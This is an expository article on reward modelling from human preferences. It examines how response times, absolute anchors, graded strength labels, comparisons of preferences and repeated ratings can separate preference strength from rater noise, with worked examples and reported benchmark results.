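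Suppose a rater made two comparisons, and the reward model gives the chosen answers leads of 1.7 and 0.5. The loss treats the ranking of the comparisons, fastest first, as a series of draws in which each comparison's chance of coming next is proportional to the exponential of its lead. A dummy item with a lead of 0 always comes last, which pushes every lead above zero. The observed order has a probability of 42% if the comparison with the larger lead was faster, and 17% if it was slower. With one comparison per group, the loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

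In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as Bradley-Terry training to reach the same performance. It didn't succeed with the real response times in MultiPref, where Kaufmann and colleagues found that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength. They suggest this may be because the recorded time also included giving reasons and rating several qualities.

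Agreement between raters worked better. When the researchers ranked comparisons by how many of the four raters agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points, and the method matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement is also just a summary of choices. Four raters may agree because they care a lot or because they judge carefully, and the improvement doesn't help separate these explanations.

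Even perfect speed rankings would not give raters a common unit, because a rater who cares half as much about everything would rank the same comparisons in the same order. The method makes raters comparable by assuming that they share one reward function.

### Absolute standards

A different approach is to label whether an answer is good enough, instead of comparing it with another. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses such labels, called anchors, to set the unit of reward in a Gaussian reward model. Such a model gives each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, as in the first version of distributional preference learning. Here s is specific to the answer and combines disagreement between raters with each rater's own errors.

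As with Thurstone's specimens, pairwise choices can't determine the zero or the unit of this scale. The paper proves that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Two thresholds are enough to fix both. If τ₁ is the lower threshold and τ₂ the higher, the share of judgments that put an answer above τ₁ is Φ((r − τ₁)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and likewise for τ₂. Applying the inverse of Φ to the two shares gives z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

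s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂),

and the mean is r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments place an answer above the lower threshold and 16% place it above the higher one, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so s is 1 and the mean is 0. If the shares are 69% and 31%, then z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so s is 2 and the mean is still 0. The distance between the thresholds thus provides a unit for measuring the spread of judgments.

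To compare two groups of raters, an analyst would have to assume that both use the same thresholds. If specialists' shares are 84% and 16% and crowd workers' are 69% and 31%, the crowd workers appear to have twice the specialists' spread. But crowd workers would give the same shares if their spread were 1 and their thresholds were −0.5 and 0.5, which would mean that they call answers good or bad more readily.

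Existing preference datasets often lack human anchors, so the experiments used scores from another reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and placed the thresholds at a low and a high percentile of those scores. The researchers trained small Llama models on four datasets in which several judges had compared each pair. With the 3-billion-parameter model and MultiPref, a Gaussian model without anchors was 73.2% accurate on RewardBench, and versions with anchors reached 78.4% to 82.1%. Training with half the anchor labels gave almost the same benefit. Anchors did not always help on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref scored 59.3% and the version with anchors from DeepSeek's smaller model scored 58.2%.

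The Bradley-Terry and Gaussian baselines did not use the external scores, so some of the improvement may have come from the information about answer quality in the Skywork and DeepSeek scores rather than from fixing the unit. Training a Bradley-Terry model with the same extra labels would help separate the two effects.

An answer's estimated standard deviation was strongly correlated with its mean without anchors, and less strongly with them. In best-of-n selection, scoring answers by a low percentile of their reward distribution instead of the mean improved the results, as judged by a separate reward model, so the standard deviations contain useful information about risk.

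It is less clear what the anchors measure. When they come from another model, rewards are in units of that model's scores. If that model learned from choices, its scores are rewards divided by its raters' noise. The labels also don't record disagreement between people, because a score is either above a threshold or below it. Uncertainty about a label reflects how well the new reward model can predict the external score, not how much people differ. To learn about raters' noise, the developer would have to ask raters whether each answer meets the standard.

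### Saying how much better

Some datasets record how strong each preference is as well as which answer was chosen. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people compared each pair of answers and rated one as slightly better, better or much better, with no option to declare a tie. Agreement between the raw ratings was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

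The team then kept the three most similar grades for each pair, averaged them, and dropped pairs where even these three were far apart or their average rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.88. The cleaning may have produced better training labels, but it also removed the disagreement that researchers could have used to estimate rater noise.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training on the results. The first ignores the grade, m, which runs from 1 to 3. The second requires the winner to lead by more than a margin, replacing log σ(gap) with log σ(gap − m). The third multiplies the loss by m. When training started from an ordinary language model, the three methods scored 91.5, 91.5 and 92.7 on RewardBench, respectively. When it started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, they scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7.

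Adding a margin changes the scale of the reward. If raters pick A 75% of the time, the best fitted gap is 1.1 without a margin, 1.8 with a margin of 1, and 3.7 with a margin of 3. A developer who adds margins without raising the KL coefficient will therefore train a policy that moves further from the reference model. Multiplying the loss by the grade leaves the gap at 1.1, provided that all choices on the pair have the same grade. Strong preferences then count for more in training, as if they appeared several times in the data. This method, the most successful in the comparison, uses grades to weight pairs rather than to measure the gap.

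In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues criticize margins and weights because developers choose them by hand. They use an ordered logit, a standard model for ratings. In this model, the rater perceives the reward gap with logistic noise and reports a grade that depends on which thresholds the perceived gap crosses. They fit the thresholds along with the rewards during training. On held-out data, the predicted grade was within one level of the actual grade about 85% of the time.

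Grades can separate preference strength from noise if all raters use the same thresholds. The table shows three raters who each pick A 75% of the time. The fourth column lists the gap at which each rater starts to say "much better".

| Rater | Reward gap | Noise scale | Threshold for "much better" | Says A is much better | Says B is much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, careful | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 29% | 4% |
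| Strong preference, careless | 2.2 | 2 | 2 | 52% | 11% |
| Weak preference, careful, uses strong words | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 52% | 11% |

The first two raters give very different grades, so an analyst who knew they shared a threshold could tell them apart. The last two are indistinguishable because one has twice the reward gap, noise and threshold of the other. A person who says "much better" readily therefore looks like someone with strong preferences and a lot of noise.

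Afsharrad and colleagues learn one set of thresholds for everyone and fix the noise scale at 1. They assume that raters use words in the same way, but don't use this to estimate how noisy each rater is. They also prove that if the model fits every grade in the training data, the gaps and thresholds can grow without limit during training, since enlarging them all together always improves the fit. They add a penalty to prevent this, and in such cases the size of the rewards depends on the penalty as well as on the raters.

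Raters' stated preference strength has so far helped only modestly in practice. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked each rater's MultiPref comparisons by whether the preference was "slight" or "clear", reward model accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.6 points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

### Comparing two preferences

Raters can avoid words like "much" by comparing one preference with another. A rater might report a stronger preference for A over B than for C over D, which means that r_A − r_B is larger than r_C − r_D. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from MACBETH, a method that decision analysts introduced in 1994.

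Direct comparisons of preference strength could solve a problem that choices leave open even for a single rater. Suppose two pairs of answers both have a reward gap of 1, but one pair is technical and has twice the noise. A reward model fitted to the rater's choices will give gaps of 1 and 0.5, and so treat the technical pair as less important. A rater who compares the two preferences directly may say they are equally strong. But this comparison is difficult, and a rater who can't follow the technical answers may underestimate the difference between them.

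The judgments don't put different raters' rewards on a common scale. Halving all of a rater's reward gaps doesn't change which gaps are larger, so a rater who cares half as much gives the same labels. To add up rewards across people, a developer would still have to assume, for example, that everyone's rewards cover the same range.

Chittepu and colleagues used the labels in DPO by making the weaker preference's current margin the minimum for the stronger one. In their first experiments, they derived the labels from language models' scores for answers in UltraFeedback. The trained model's answers beat ordinary DPO's 62.4% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a version that used the score differences directly as margins. In a second test with 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1 produced the labels by comparing pairs of preferences, and the win rates were 62.2% and 56.9%, respectively. GPT-4.1's labels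 agreed with the order of the score differences 75.4% of the time.

A version of DPO that compared every preference with weaker ones predicted 80% of held-out choices correctly, against 71% for ordinary DPO. When the researchers replaced the labels with random ones, its accuracy rose slightly. They conclude that the improvement may come mainly from how the method selects pairs rather than from preference strength.

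No people took part in either experiment. It is therefore unknown how reliably human raters can compare preferences about unrelated questions.

### Asking the same person again

Asking a rater the same question more than once gives the most direct evidence of inconsistency. If a rater picks A 90% of the time, two separate judgments of the pair will agree in 82% of cases. If the rate is 75%, they will agree in 63%. Repeated questions can show that one person's judgments vary, which a single choice from each of many people can't. But the rate of agreement depends only on the choice probability, which in turn depends only on r/s, so we can't tell from repeated choices whether an inconsistent rater is careless or nearly indifferent.

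Repeated ratings can separate preference strength from noise because a rating scale has its own unit. If a rater gives A an average of 80 points and B an average of 60, and repeated ratings of either answer vary by about 10 points, then the preference is 20 points strong and the noise is 10 points. Comparing this rater with another requires assuming that a point means the same to both. Someone who spreads their ratings over twice as much of the scale will appear to have twice the preference strength and twice the noise.

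Few datasets include repeat ratings of the same item by the same person. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found two in which the same person had rated identical or very similar items from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a person's ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, the figure was 36%. One PRISM rater gave the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100. One PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

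The size of these differences suggests that a single noise scale is too simple. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of rating pairs for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. If all rating errors followed the same normal distribution, its standard deviation would be about 15 points, and only 51% of the pairs would differ by 15 points or less, but 71% did. Either some raters are much noisier than others, or most ratings are fairly careful and a few are far off.

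Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many inconsistent answers may come from people who have no opinion, or who form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, rather than from noise around a real preference. They classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange differently, and judged that 57% reflected no real preference and 32% a preference formed on the spot. These proportions depend on the researchers' reading of each exchange and cover only rating differences of at least 15 points. If the classification is right, estimating a noise scale for such answers would not help, because there would be no stable reward to recover.

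In PluriHarms, inconsistency was also related to opinion. The less consistent half of the raters rated harm 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. These results cast doubt on the basic SALC model's assumption that noise and taste are independent.

The limits of the scale could explain part of the relationship. Someone who rates most requests near 100 has little room to vary their ratings, and someone who gives every request 100 without reading it will look perfectly consistent. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore remove people with more moderate views rather than careless people.

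Demographic, political, psychological and behavioural variables explained almost none of the differences in consistency. This result gives little support to heteroskedastic logits that predict noise from a rater's background, such as the one Liu and colleagues fitted to PRISM, though raters did different tasks in the two datasets.

Consistency also doesn't show that two raters are answering the same question. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. Repeating questions would then show a small noise scale for both raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for this problem, such as interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria.
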